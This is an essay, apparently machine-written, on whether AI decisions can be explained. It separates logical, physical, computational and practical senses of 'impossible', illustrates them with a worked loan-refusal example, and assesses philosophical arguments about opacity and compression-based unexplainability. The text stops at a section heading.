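# Is it impossible to explain an AI's decisions? Telling logical, physical, computational and practical limits apart

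## Reasons, causes and four senses of "impossible"

Explaining a decision by an artificial intelligence (AI) system means saying why the system produced that output and not another. Lenders, hospitals and public bodies use such systems for decisions that matter a good deal to the people affected, who often want to know why they were made. The usual complaint is that the system is a black box, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but can't follow what happens in between. A field called explainable AI tries to make that process understandable, though some people doubt that it can. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) defines the opacity of AI systems as "the difficulty, and sometimes impossibility" of understanding why they decide as they do.

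Saying that a decision is impossible to explain is different from saying that it is hard to explain, and "impossible" can mean several things. In an example from the same paper, a black-box model refuses a loan to a character named Steve. Suppose Steve asks for the reasons and the lender replies that they "cannot be reconstructed". Reconstruction means working out after the fact which reasons or internal causes produced a particular action. The lender may mean that Steve's request contradicts itself, because he wants a one-line rule that agrees exactly with a model no one-line rule can match. It may mean that the physical traces of the decision are gone, so no one could find out from anything that remains how it came about. Perhaps everything is on file, but no computer could finish searching it. Or perhaps the lender rents the model from a firm that keeps its workings secret, and the lender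 has neither the staff nor the money to find out more.

What Steve should do next depends on which kind of impossibility the lender means. If his request is contradictory, he can only ask for something else. If the records are gone, he is too late, though better record-keeping might help the next applicant. If finding the complete answer would take too much computation, he may still be able to get a good partial one. If the lender only lacks access and money, the obstacle is the lender's own situation, which a determined regulator could change.

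### Having a reason and acting on it

Philosophers of action distinguish a normative reason, which favours doing something, from a motivating reason, in light of which someone does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to have it. But a corrupt Chancellor may introduce it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reduction in obesity would then justify the tax but not explain why she introduced it. The aim of reconstructing a decision is to find the motivating reason.

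The American philosopher Donald Davidson turned this difference into an argument about causes in 1963. As Speaks (2004) explains in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Davidson held that an agent's reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind, and that the pair causes the action. He argued that showing how the attitude and belief made sense of the action is not enough to explain it, because someone may have a good reason to do a thing, and go on to do it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". An explanation must also say that the person acted because of the reason, and Davidson saw no real alternative to reading that "because" causally.

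Suppose a human loan officer handles Steve's application instead of the model. She knows that his debts are high, and she also dislikes his neighbourhood. She has both in mind when she refuses him, and her letter mentions the debts. The truth of the letter depends on what made her refuse him, so checking that his debts were high isn't enough to establish it.

Not everyone accepts Davidson's second step. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, agrees that reasons are causes but thinks Davidson's argument for it is faulty, since opponents have met his challenge in more than one way. Capraru instead argues that people often do what they have reason to do, which would be an astonishing coincidence if their reasons caused nothing. Causation is also not sufficient for acting for a reason. Davidson himself described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and believes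 that loosening his grip would do it. This want and belief so unnerve him that he loosens his grip without intending to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the once dominant view that reasons are mental states is now a minority one. Judging claims about AI requires only distinguishing a reason that fits an action from the reason that produced it, not settling these disputes.

Babic and colleagues argue that popular explanation software falls into this gap. LIME, for example, builds a simple substitute for the black-box model after the fact, tailored to a single applicant. The substitute adds up weighted inputs such as income and debt, and it would also have refused Steve. The lender can then tell Steve what percentage higher his income needed to be for him to get the loan. For another applicant, Stacey, LIME would produce different weights. Babic and colleagues call the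 result a rationalization, which supplies at most a normative reason.

That is a fair criticism of reading LIME's weights as the model's own reasons, but it applies to only one family of methods, and another might do better. A scoring model also may not have motivating reasons to find, since it has no evident wants or beliefs, though it certainly has internal causes. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the system computes, whether or not it sounds plausible, so one can ask for a faithful explanation without first deciding whether the system has a mind.

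### Actual causes

An actual cause is what produced a particular outcome. High debt tends to lead to loan refusals, but that does not show that Steve's debt caused his. The lender may have turned him down over a missing signature.

The natural way to check whether one event caused another is to ask what would have happened without the first. In an example from Collins's *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, Suzy throws a rock and a bottle shatters. The bottle wouldn't have shattered if she hadn't thrown the rock, so her throw counts as a cause. Lawyers call this the "but for" test. In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on it, in which a cause leads to its effect through a chain of events, each of which would not have happened without the one before. *The Paradoxes of Time Travel: 50 Years Later* (Wasserman, 2026) gives the example of starting a car, where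 the ignition sends no signal unless the key is turned, and the engine doesn't start without the signal.

The test fails when two causes are each enough. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose debts exceed a ceiling and anyone whose income falls below a floor, and Steve fails on both counts. The lender would still have refused him if he had failed on only one, so neither his debts nor his income passes the test on its own. Yet nobody would conclude that the refusal had no cause. The test also fails when there is a backup cause, such as a second rock that would have hit the bottle a moment after Suzy's. Philosophers call these cases preemption, and doubts about them led Lewis to revise the theory fairly radically, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*.

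Andreas and Guenther (2022) instead propose, roughly, setting aside the information that the outcome occurred and then asking whether the candidate cause would bring it about. Steve's debts and his income both meet that condition, so both count as causes, which is the answer most people would give. Philosophers have not settled on a definition of causation, but the lender can still explain its decision. Both of its rules are visible, and "you failed two tests, either of which was enough" is a good explanation.

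### Visible arithmetic, invisible reasons

The lender's two rules are easy to read because a person wrote them. Many modern AI systems are neural networks, and nobody writes their rules.

A neural network is a mathematical function that consists of many small units in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes on the total after a simple adjustment. A common adjustment is to replace negative totals with zero. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, the output is then

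max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the w's are the weights and b is the constant. A training program typically starts from random weights, compares the network's outputs with known answers in past cases, and nudges the weights to shrink the error, over and over again.

Here is an invented network small enough to read. Let i be an applicant's income and d the applicant's debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars. One unit computes max(0, 2d − i), and another computes max(0, i − 5). The score is the first output minus three times the second, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 1. Steve earns $40,000 and owes $30,000. The first unit gives 2 and the second gives 0, so his score is 2 and the lender refuses him. If he had owed $25,000, he would have scored 1 and got the loan. We can even describe the units in words. The first responds when debt exceeds half of income, and the second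 lowers the score of people who earn more than $50,000.

A larger network might have 100 inputs, three layers of 1,000 units each and one output. It would have 2,101,000 weights, not counting the constants, and a single decision would take about that many multiplications. An ordinary laptop can do them in well under a second and can print a complete record of them. Anyone with a copy of the network can also change an input or a weight, run it again and see how the output changes. But no line of the printout reads "debts too high for this income". Training rewards accurate outputs, and it need not produce units that match anything a person could name. A consideration like that one may be spread across hundreds of units, each of which also has other functions. Researchers look for circuits, meaning parts of a network said to carry out a particular behaviour, but the printout does not show where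 to look. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, pose the same problem with billions of weights or more.

Using a simpler model in the first place sometimes works, but Babic and colleagues object that a simple model of equal accuracy can be very hard to find, and in some cases may not exist. Without one, Steve has to choose between a full printout, which is faithful but unreadable, and a LIME-style summary, which is readable but may not be faithful. He wants an explanation that is both faithful and readable, and people tend to call that combination impossible.

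### What "can" takes for granted

Whether anyone can give Steve what he wants depends on which facts we hold fixed. Lewis (1976) argued in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* that to say something can happen is to say that it is compatible with certain facts, and that context determines which ones. An ape can't speak Finnish, because its larynx and nervous system won't allow it. Lewis's larynx and nervous system would, but he had never learnt the language. So "Lewis can speak Finnish" is true if we hold only his anatomy fixed, and false if we also hold his education fixed.

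The paper's main example is Tim, a time traveller who lies in wait for his grandfather in 1921. Tim can kill him if we consider only the rifle, the training and the clear view, but not if we also consider that Grandfather died in bed in 1957. Lewis thought both ways of talking were reasonable, but that it was a mistake to switch between them and conclude that time travel is contradictory. A lender makes much the same mistake if it says that nobody can explain the model because nobody on its staff can, and then treats the question as closed for everyone.

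Lewis's formula needs some repair. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, takes "compossible" to mean logically compatible, and points out that speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learnt it. The obvious remedy is to hold fixed some laws about how people acquire languages, along with the fact that the person never learnt Finnish. The facts held fixed must also be relevant. Garrett notes that his speaking Finnish is compatible with the identity of the current President, which has no bearing on whether he can speak it.

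Another of Garrett's objections matters more for AI. The fact that something won't happen doesn't make it impossible. If nobody will kill the President next year, it doesn't follow that nobody can. Similarly, a lender that has the model, the staff and the money but would rather not look has told Steve only that it won't explain the decision. Wasserman, following the philosopher Kadri Vihvelin, describes an everyday sense of "can" in which people can do something only if they would succeed, or at least might, if they tried. So when someone claims that an AI's decision can't be explained, it is worth asking whether anyone competent has tried.

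### The four grades

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists ten uses of "cannot", including some about chess and etiquette. Claims about explaining AI need four grades of impossibility: logical, physical, computational and practical. They differ mainly in which facts each one holds fixed.

Of the four senses, logical impossibility relies on the fewest assumptions. By the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, something is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic. Here those laws include the theorems of mathematics, so something is logically impossible if it contradicts itself or a theorem. A married bachelor is logically impossible, and the small network described earlier provides an AI example. For incomes up to $50,000, it refuses anyone whose debt exceeds $5,000 plus half their income. Above that income,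 the limit is twice their income minus $70,000. Steve's limit is therefore $25,000. If Stacey earns $60,000, her limit is $50,000, whereas Steve's formula would have given her $35,000. No single straight-line rule can match both income ranges, because the boundary bends. That limit is permanent, but it doesn't stop us from explaining the network's decisions, since the two-part rule is exact and takes two sentences to state.

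Nomological impossibility adds the laws of nature and the physical facts of the case. Nothing can travel faster than light, though the idea of something doing so involves no contradiction. It follows that an engineer on Earth cannot have the log of a Mars rover's decision one second after the rover makes it, because light takes about three minutes to cover the distance even when Mars is at its nearest. (Some philosophers think that the laws of nature could not have been otherwise, which would make this a deeper kind of impossibility than it looks. The engineer waits three minutes either way.)

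A problem is computationally impossible if no algorithm solves every case of it, or if none does so within feasible resources as the cases grow. For example, no known method finds the shortest delivery route on every possible map without the work growing unmanageably as stops are added. Suppose Steve asks the AI for the smallest sufficient reason for its refusal, meaning the smallest set of entries on his form that guarantees the decision whatever the other entries are. With 20 entries, there are 1,048,576 possible sets. With 60, there are more than a billion billion, and a machine testing a billion sets a second would need over 36 years to check them all. The size of this search doesn't prove that the problem is computationally impossible, because a cleverer method might skip most of the sets, and a proof would have to cover such methods too.

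Something is practically impossible for particular people when they cannot do it with the tools, access, money and time they have. The encyclopedia's example is getting from London to New York in less than an hour, which travellers cannot do because nobody has built a plane that fast. The AI example is the lender with a rented model. Babic and colleagues observe that some systems are black boxes only because their developers claim them as trade secrets. In those cases, the developer may be able to explain decisions that the lender cannot.

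In *Technology and Epistemic Possibility*, Record argues that what people can know often depends on technology in this way, and gives an example from the Manhattan Project. Its scientists gained new knowledge once they began to run Monte Carlo calculations, which use random numbers to estimate results too hard to derive directly. The historian Peter Galison holds that nothing could have replaced the ENIAC, an early electronic computer. Jon Agar thinks the existing ways of calculating would have been enough once people had the Monte Carlo idea. So a practical limit may come from a missing machine or a missing method, and historians disagree about which it was in this case, even with hindsight. The same uncertainty applies to the claim that nobody can explain today's networks, and we don't yet have hindsight to help settle it.

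### How the grades nest

Lewis's point about "can" explains why the grades form an order. A task that contradicts some set of facts also contradicts any larger set that includes them. Logical impossibility holds only logic and mathematics fixed. The other grades hold these fixed too, so a logically impossible task is impossible in every grade. Likewise, no lender can do what the laws of nature forbid, whatever its budget.

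These implications don't hold in reverse. Faster-than-light travel is physically impossible but logically possible. No airline can fly from London to New York in an hour, but the trip would break no law of nature, and a satellite in low orbit covers the distance in about twelve minutes. A 36-year search doesn't violate the laws of physics either. The lender with the rented model may face a problem that any competent programmer could solve in an afternoon if they had the files.

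The computational grade does not fit neatly into this order. One half of it, undecidability, is a logical impossibility. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the run will ever stop, so a program that could would contradict a theorem. Yet many single cases are easy, since a program that prints one word and ends will obviously stop. The impossibility applies to the whole class of cases, not to each one, and Steve is asking about only one refusal.

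The other half, intractability, concerns how the work grows as cases get larger, so it has no direct bearing on a particular network of fixed size. Claims of intractability also usually rest on conjectures. When computer scientists call a problem NP-hard, they mean that no algorithm is fast on all its cases unless P equals NP. Most of them believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. The computational grade therefore belongs between the nomological and the practical only when the demand covers every case, because if no feasible method handles all cases, nobody today has one that does. A claim that a single decision is impossible to explain has to be checked for that decision.

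The evidence that bears on a claim differs accordingly, as does the chance that waiting will help.

| Grade | What would establish it | What would refute it | Can time change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | A proof that the request, exactly stated, contradicts itself or a theorem | An error in the proof, or one genuine example of the thing | No. Steve can only change the request |
| Nomological | A well-supported law of nature, plus the physical facts of the case | A demonstration, or evidence that the law or the facts are otherwise | The laws stay put, though physicists may revise their account of them. The facts can get worse, as when records decay |
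| Computational: no algorithm | A theorem that no algorithm solves every case | An error in the proof. Solving some cases refutes nothing | Not for the whole class. A narrower class may have an algorithm |
| Computational: no feasible algorithm | A proof that the work outgrows feasible resources, usually on condition that a conjecture holds | An algorithm that is fast on every case | Yes, if the conjecture turns out false. Faster machines only raise the size of case within reach |
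| Practical | A record of what named people have, what they tried and why it failed | One success by those people with those means | Yes, in either direction: tools improve, and access can end |

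## Stating exactly what is said to be impossible

The lender's phrase "cannot be reconstructed" is too vague to test against any of these grades, and a stronger phrase can be just as vague. The blog post *Neural networks are rather transparent* (2017) quotes a passage from the blog SlateStarCodex in which a future prisoner asks why he didn't get parole and is told that "nobody knows and it's impossible to find out even in principle". Nobody can check that answer without knowing who was looking, what they had to look at, and what they would have accepted as finding out, even though "even in principle" sounds like the logical grade.

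The remedy is to rewrite the claim with six slots:

**Agent A, with access E and budget B, cannot recover target T to standard S, holding facts F fixed.**

If a speaker leaves a slot empty, the listener has to fill it, often with something the speaker couldn't defend. Taken literally, the answer about parole means that no one, whatever information and money they had, could find out anything about how the decision was made. That is false of any neural network whose weights and inputs have been saved, since a computer can print all of the arithmetic. The speaker presumably meant something narrower, and filling in the slots is a way to find out what.

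### The six slots

The agent is whoever has to do the recovering, whether one person, a profession, everyone alive or any possible reasoner. The larger loan network described earlier needs about 2.1 million multiplications for a decision. A clerk who did one every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about two years without a day off. So the claim that the multiplications cannot be checked within a month is true of one clerk but false of a thousand, who could share the work and finish in a day.

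Access is the information that the agent can get at. It might include the letter, the application, the weights, the records of training, or permission to send the model new applications and see what comes back. Suppose the lender uses the small network with two units, and Steve has only his letter. He can't tell how much debt the lender would have allowed someone on his income. Now let him submit test applications, and change nothing else. If he keeps his income at $40,000 and halves the range of possible debts each time, he can find the limit between zero and $100,000 to the nearest dollar in 17 tries. (He would have to assume that more debt never helps an applicant, which happens to be true of this network.)

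A system can be opaque even to people with complete access to it. AI3SD's recorded talk *Interpreting opacity* starts from the puzzle that leading designers call their own neural networks opaque, even though we know everything that goes on inside them, and usually the training data and methods too. These designers have about as much access as anyone could want, so whatever they lack must belong in another slot.

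The budget covers time, money, staff and computing power. One machine cannot finish the 36-year search through sets of form entries within a month, but a thousand such machines would finish it in about two weeks.

The target is what the agent is trying to find out, and much confusion about AI starts here. Someone might want the complete arithmetic of a decision, a change that would have reversed it, or its internal causes in terms a person can follow. The forum post *Deep neural networks are not opaque* compares a weight-by-weight account of a network to an atom-by-atom account of a gas, which is too detailed for most purposes. Understanding a gas takes quantities such as temperature, pressure and volume, and researchers have not agreed on the equivalent quantities for networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists how to decompose a network among the open problems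 of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks produce their outputs. The claim that nobody can find a network's parts is hard to assess while experts disagree about what counts as a part.

Another possible target is why the network has its particular weights, which is a question about its training. For example, a model might have a single weight that starts at 0. After each past case, the training program moves the weight halfway towards the correct answer, which is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. If a default comes first and a repayment second, the weight goes to 0.5 and then to 0.25. In the opposite order, it stays at 0 and then goes to 0.5. An auditor explaining why the weight is 0.25 has to know the order of the cases or work it out, which is easy with two cases but may be hopeless with ten million. She doesn't need this history to explain what the finished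 model does with the weight.

The standard is how good the answer has to be. Suppose an auditor takes the small network's rule for lower incomes, a debt limit of $5,000 plus half of income, and applies it to everyone. If 95 applicants in 100 earn $50,000 or less, the rule gets at least 95 decisions in 100 right. It meets a standard of 95 per cent but not the complete accuracy that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy demands of explanations. Courts and regulators have their own standards. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. If they are right, people who claim that explanation is impossible should state precisely which standard they mean.

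The last slot holds the facts that the speaker treats as given, as in Lewis's example of speaking Finnish. Suppose a contract forbids the lender to open the vendor's model. The lender cannot inspect the weights if we treat the contract as given, but it can if we allow for a new one. A speaker who adds "even in principle" treats very little as given, perhaps only logic and the laws of nature, which makes the claim much harder to defend.

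### Three versions of the loan claim

The claim in the same refusal can be true or false, depending on what the agent has to work with. Suppose the explanation must give a single change to Steve's figures that would have reversed the decision, with the amount correct to the nearest dollar. The lender is still using the small network.

*Steve, with only the refusal letter and a month of evenings, cannot establish what single change would have reversed the decision, holding fixed that the lender will answer no questions.* This is true. His letter is consistent with a model that refuses anyone who owes more than $20,000, with one that refuses anyone who earns less than $60,000, and with many others. Being cleverer wouldn't help him, because the letter doesn't contain the answer. But this version would be just as true if a human loan officer had written the letter, so it has nothing to do with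 AI.

*An auditor with the weights but not Steve's application, and a month of working time, cannot establish what single change would have reversed the decision, holding fixed that nobody will show her the application.* This is also true, even though she understands the model completely and can write out the lender's entire rule in two sentences. She doesn't know what Steve earned or owed. The lender would have refused an applicant who earned $40,000 and owed $30,000, and that applicant would have needed to owe $5,000 less. It would also have refused one who earned $90,000 and owed $120,000, who would have needed to owe $10,000 less.

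*An auditor with the weights, the application and a month to work cannot establish what single change would have reversed the decision.* This is false whatever else we hold fixed. She can work out with a pencil in a few minutes that Steve would have got the loan if he had owed $25,000 or earned $50,000.

She would need a computer for the larger network, but the work would not take a month. If she tried 1,000 values for each of the 100 entries on the form, changing one entry at a time, she would need 100,000 runs and about 210 billion multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can finish in minutes. Her answers would be only as precise as the spacing between the values she tried. If no run reversed the refusal, she would learn that none of the single-entry changes she tested would have been enough, which is also worth telling Steve.

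The lender may reply that by reasons it meant an account of the internal causes that is both faithful and readable. That is a fair reply, but it changes the target and the standard. The new claim is still false for the small network, since two sentences are enough to give such an account. Nothing said so far shows whether it is true for the larger network. The versions about Steve's letter and the missing application are true, but they are no evidence for this one.

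### Opaque to whom?

Philosophers have argued most about the agent. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defined a process as epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at t. These are roughly the steps that matter for deciding whether to accept the output. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Humphreys wanted to show that science had come to depend on methods that people cannot follow. Philosophers have since applied the idea of opacity to neural networks, as in Raleigh and Knoks's *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (2025).

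"Essentially" is a strong word for Humphreys's evidence, which is that simulations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand "in practice". Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, reads the word more mildly, taking opacity to be essential when agents have no realistic way past the constraints they face, whether or not it holds in every logically possible world. Humphreys also allows that a new mathematical solution could make a simulation's opacity disappear, which fits the milder reading because human nature would not have changed. So citing essential opacity is not enough to show that nobody could explain a network even in principle.

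A large language model is opaque to an unaided person under this definition. A model that uses 100 billion weights does roughly 100 billion multiplications for each word or piece of a word it produces, and the clerk would need more than 30,000 years to do them without a break. But compressing a film also takes too many steps for a person to follow, and nobody finds that mysterious. Following every step would not help a person understand the model. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

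Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, raises the related objection that Humphreys never makes clear what the relevant elements are or what it takes to know them. If the elements are large, such as the state of a simulated climate on a given date, then scientists can know them, and the simulation isn't opaque. If they are as small as single additions, then whether each one is relevant is doubtful. In the template's terms, Humphreys filled in the agent but left the target and the standard unclear. Beisbart would call a method opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition is closer to Steve's complaint, and it treats opacity as a difficulty that people can sometimes reduce.

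Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, argues that a large simulation program is opaque because its builders failed to divide it into manageable components, not because of human nature. Programmers who take shortcuts to get a program working end up with errors and code that nobody understands. Newman cites Li and colleagues, who found that in one large system, defects spanning several components took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as defects within one, and were six to eight times as likely to survive from one release to the next. Newman agrees that nobody can check every possible path through a large program, but thinks nobody needs to if its builders have separated the parts well.

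This is a good answer to Humphreys about software that people write, including the ordinary software around a neural network, such as the code that stores applications. It applies less well to the network itself, because training set the weights and no programmer decided what each part would do. Better engineering may produce networks with cleaner parts, but it won't explain a refusal Steve has already received.

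Newman also denies that size itself makes software opaque. Size clearly matters for networks, since the small loan network is easy to read and has the same kind of units as the larger one. But size can't be the whole explanation. A lender could keep a list of a million rules, one for each combination of a narrow income band and a narrow debt band. Nobody could take in the whole list, but the one rule that covered Steve would explain his refusal. A large network's decisions are harder to explain because thousands or millions of weights may contribute to each one at once.

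### Degrees of opacity, and opacity for everyone

If opacity is a matter of difficulty, it ought to come in degrees, as San Pedro (2020), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues. It can differ between two agents, between two processes, and for one agent over time, although an agent's nature may set a minimum. San Pedro's example is a simulated pendulum. If the pendulum has length L and hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, its motion obeys

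d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0.

San Pedro treats this as an equation for a computer to solve numerically, in steps too numerous for a person to follow. When the swings are small, however, sin θ is almost equal to θ. An expert can swap one for the other and write down the solution

θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t),

where θ₀ is the angle from which the pendulum starts. The swap is off by about half a per cent at 10 degrees and by 21 per cent at 60. (Mathematicians have had an exact solution for large swings since the nineteenth century, in terms of what they call elliptic functions, so the pendulum is less opaque than San Pedro supposes.) The expert has made the process transparent, but only by changing the target from all swings to small ones.

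A similar move works for the loan networks, with no loss of accuracy. Each unit is either off and passes on zero, or on and passes on its total unchanged. For a given applicant, an auditor can note which units are on, delete the others and multiply out what remains. The result is always a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. For Steve, the small network reduces to 2d − i, twice his debt minus his income. The larger network would reduce to 100 weights and a constant. Each sum is exact for Steve and for anyone whose application switches on the same units, though it may be wrong for everyone else. A hundred weights may still be too many for Steve to make sense of, but they are much less opaque than the full printout.

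San Pedro objects that the expert knowledge behind such help may itself be opaque. In that case the expert has absorbed the opacity or moved it around without removing it. Steve probably can't do the multiplying out himself. If he takes the auditor's word for the result, he gets a simpler explanation but has to trust another person. Whether the opacity is gone depends on whether the agent in the claim is Steve or the auditor.

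In the cases so far, a better or better-informed agent could always make some progress. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that in some simulations and machine-learning processes the agent's limitations can't explain the opacity, because it doesn't arise from them and wouldn't change if they did. The loan example contains two cases that fit this description. No amount of intelligence would let Steve work out the lender's model from his letter, and no reasoner could find a one-line rule that matches the small network exactly, because there isn't one. Both claims would still be true with "anyone" in the agent slot.

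Alvarado is right, then, that blaming the agent is sometimes a mistake. But an impossibility that holds for every agent may still depend entirely on what is in the other slots, and changing those may remove it. Steve needs more access, and the person who wants an exact rule needs to accept two lines instead of one.

### A person, a person with a computer, and a person with an AI

Most claims that "we" cannot explain AI don't specify what help we are allowed. Mathematicians and philosophers argued over what help to allow in checking the proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Appel and Haken proved it by using a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations. As Beisbart recounts, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded in 1979 that mathematicians could not survey the proof, because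 they could not check it by hand in a reasonable time. Paul Teller objected that Appel and Haken had surveyed every configuration, using a computer.

Tymoczko's claim is true of mathematicians without computers and Teller's is true of mathematicians with them, so they need not disagree about what anyone can do. For explaining AI, the relevant agent is usually Teller's, a person with a computer. Astronomers observe distant galaxies even though they need telescopes to do so, and Humphreys regards computers as the numerical counterparts of scientific instruments, according to a review of his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Likewise, an auditor who uses a laptop to find the debt at which Steve would have got the loan has found it herself. She can confirm the answer by running the model once at that figure and once a dollar above it.

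An AI assistant differs from the auditor's other instruments because it can supply the explanation itself, so she has to check whether that explanation is faithful. Suppose the assistant reports the small network's rule for lower incomes as if it covered everyone. She can run the network on 100,000 made-up applicants and compare its decisions with the rule. The rule will fail for some of the higher earners, and she can ask the assistant to try again. A failure proves the rule wrong, although passing the test would not prove it right for every possible applicant. If she can check the assistant's work in this way, it makes sense to count the assistant among her tools and say that she has explained the decision.

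The assistant might instead produce an account so long, or in such unfamiliar terms, that she can neither follow nor test it. She would not have explained anything, but the assistant might have, so it might be wrong to say that no agent could. Humphreys distinguishes a "hybrid" situation, in which people do science partly with machines, from a fully automated one, and argues that we can ignore human abilities altogether only in the automated case. Steve's case is hybrid because he is the one who wants to understand. An explanation that only a machine can follow would refute the claim that no agent can explain his refusal, but Steve still would not understand it.

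It is therefore best to say whether a claim is about an unaided person, a person with ordinary software or a person with an AI assistant, because evidence about one may not apply to the others. If a team of researchers failed to explain a network in 2017, that is good evidence about what they could do with the tools they had then, but much weaker evidence about whether an auditor with a current AI model could explain the same network.

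## Checking proofs that no short explanation can be exact

A cleverer assistant can't help if a theorem rules out the explanation itself. Several papers offer such theorems, and if they are correct, the limit holds for every auditor, whatever the budget. They all treat an explanation as a shortened copy of the model. Some models can't be shortened without losing information, so no explanation of them can be both short and exact. Whether this matters to Steve depends on what the lender would have to shorten and how exact the explanation must be.

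### The compression argument

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining "certain decisions" in a way that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". His example is a mortgage lender whose neural network uses a hundred facts about each applicant. Like Steve's lender, this one can give either an exact but useless printout or a readable summary, which here names the one or two facts that counted most. He argues that the summary would be inaccurate because the other 98 facts also contributed and the decision could have been different without them.

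One example doesn't show that every explanation must fail in one of these ways, so he turns to lossless compression, which rewrites a file in a shorter form from which a computer can recover it exactly. He treats explaining as a kind of compression because a useful explanation has to be simpler than the whole model and still keep everything relevant to the decision. He encodes the model and its data as a single whole number, and no lossless method can shorten every number.

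The proof is a matter of counting. There are eight strings of three bits, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter strings: four with two bits, two with one bit, and the empty string. If every three-bit string had a shorter code, two of them would have to share one, and nobody could tell which of the two it stood for. The same reasoning works for longer strings. There are 2^N strings of N bits, and the number of codes at least 10 bits shorter is

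1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(N−10) = 2^(N−9) − 1.

Dividing by 2^N gives less than 1/512. So any code shortens fewer than 1 in 500 strings by 10 bits or more, and fewer than 1 in 500,000 by 20 bits or more.

No future computer will overcome this limit. But the limit is a fact about strings in general, whereas Steve was refused by one particular network. To reach a conclusion about him, we need two more premises: that a trained network is like most strings, and that explaining one decision requires a code for the whole network. Yampolskiy gives little argument for either.

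### Is a trained network like most strings?

Most strings look random, but the files people care about usually don't. Kolmogorov complexity, the standard measure of this difference, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can include a translator for another. The string 01 repeated a million times has two million characters, yet a program of fewer than 100 characters prints it. Nearly every string has a Kolmogorov complexity close to its own length, by the counting argument, but the repeated string is an exception and a network might be one too.

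The larger loan network has 100 inputs and 2.1 million weights, which fill about 34 million bits at 16 bits a weight. If each input is the answer to a yes-or-no question, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to fill in the form, and a table listing the decision for each would need that many bits. For nearly all such tables, no description is much shorter than the table itself. But the network describes its own table in less than 1/10^22 as many bits, so its decision rule is extremely untypical.

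Many different files of weights give exactly the same decisions, which is a problem for anyone who defends the argument by applying it to the file instead of the table. The weights may well look random, since training usually starts from random numbers. But the network has three layers of 1,000 units, and in exact arithmetic we can shuffle the units within a layer, along with their connections, without changing any output. A description of the decisions can therefore leave out the order of the units, which saves about 25,000 bits. A saving that large would be almost impossible for a random string, but every ordinary network of this shape allows it, because a description of the decisions doesn't have to reproduce the file.

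Some networks must be far more compressible than that. If a program learns Go only by playing against itself, and its developers fix the starting point of its random number generator, then a few thousand lines of code determine all of its weights, even if there are 20 million of them. The network's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore tiny for its size. But nobody would accept those lines as an explanation of a move, because getting a move from them requires repeating the training. Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length but not its running time, so a low value doesn't mean that people can understand the network.

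Probably nobody could prove that the lender's own network has no much shorter exact description. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that any formal system has a limit beyond which it cannot prove how complex a particular string is, a theorem included in *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021). Nearly all long strings are incompressible, but past that limit nobody can prove that any particular one is. It is easier to prove that a shorter description exists, because one example is enough.

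### From the whole model to one decision

The second premise fails even for incompressible models. Suppose the lender with a million rules set each one by tossing a coin. The list takes a million bits, and the chance that any program could describe it in at least 10 fewer bits is below 1 in 500. The lender can still explain Steve's refusal exactly by reading out the one-line rule that covers him, which is the true reason for the refusal even though it is a terrible one.

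Short explanations can also be exact when every input contributes something. Suppose the mortgage network adds up a score from its hundred facts and refuses anyone who scores above 1. An applicant's debt and income alone contribute 2 points, and the other 98 facts together can lower the score by at most half a point. Those 98 facts affected the score, but "your debt and income were enough for a refusal, whatever else was on the form" is still completely accurate. Not every decision has a sufficient reason as short as this one, and finding one may take a lot of computation, but Yampolskiy is wrong to infer that an explanation is inaccurate because it leaves out inputs that contributed.

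He considers an AI that makes only decisions it can explain, but objects that it would no longer make the best decisions, which could be dangerous. That may be true of some tasks, but showing it would take evidence of how much the restriction reduces accuracy, and the counting argument provides no such evidence.

### Explanations as proofs

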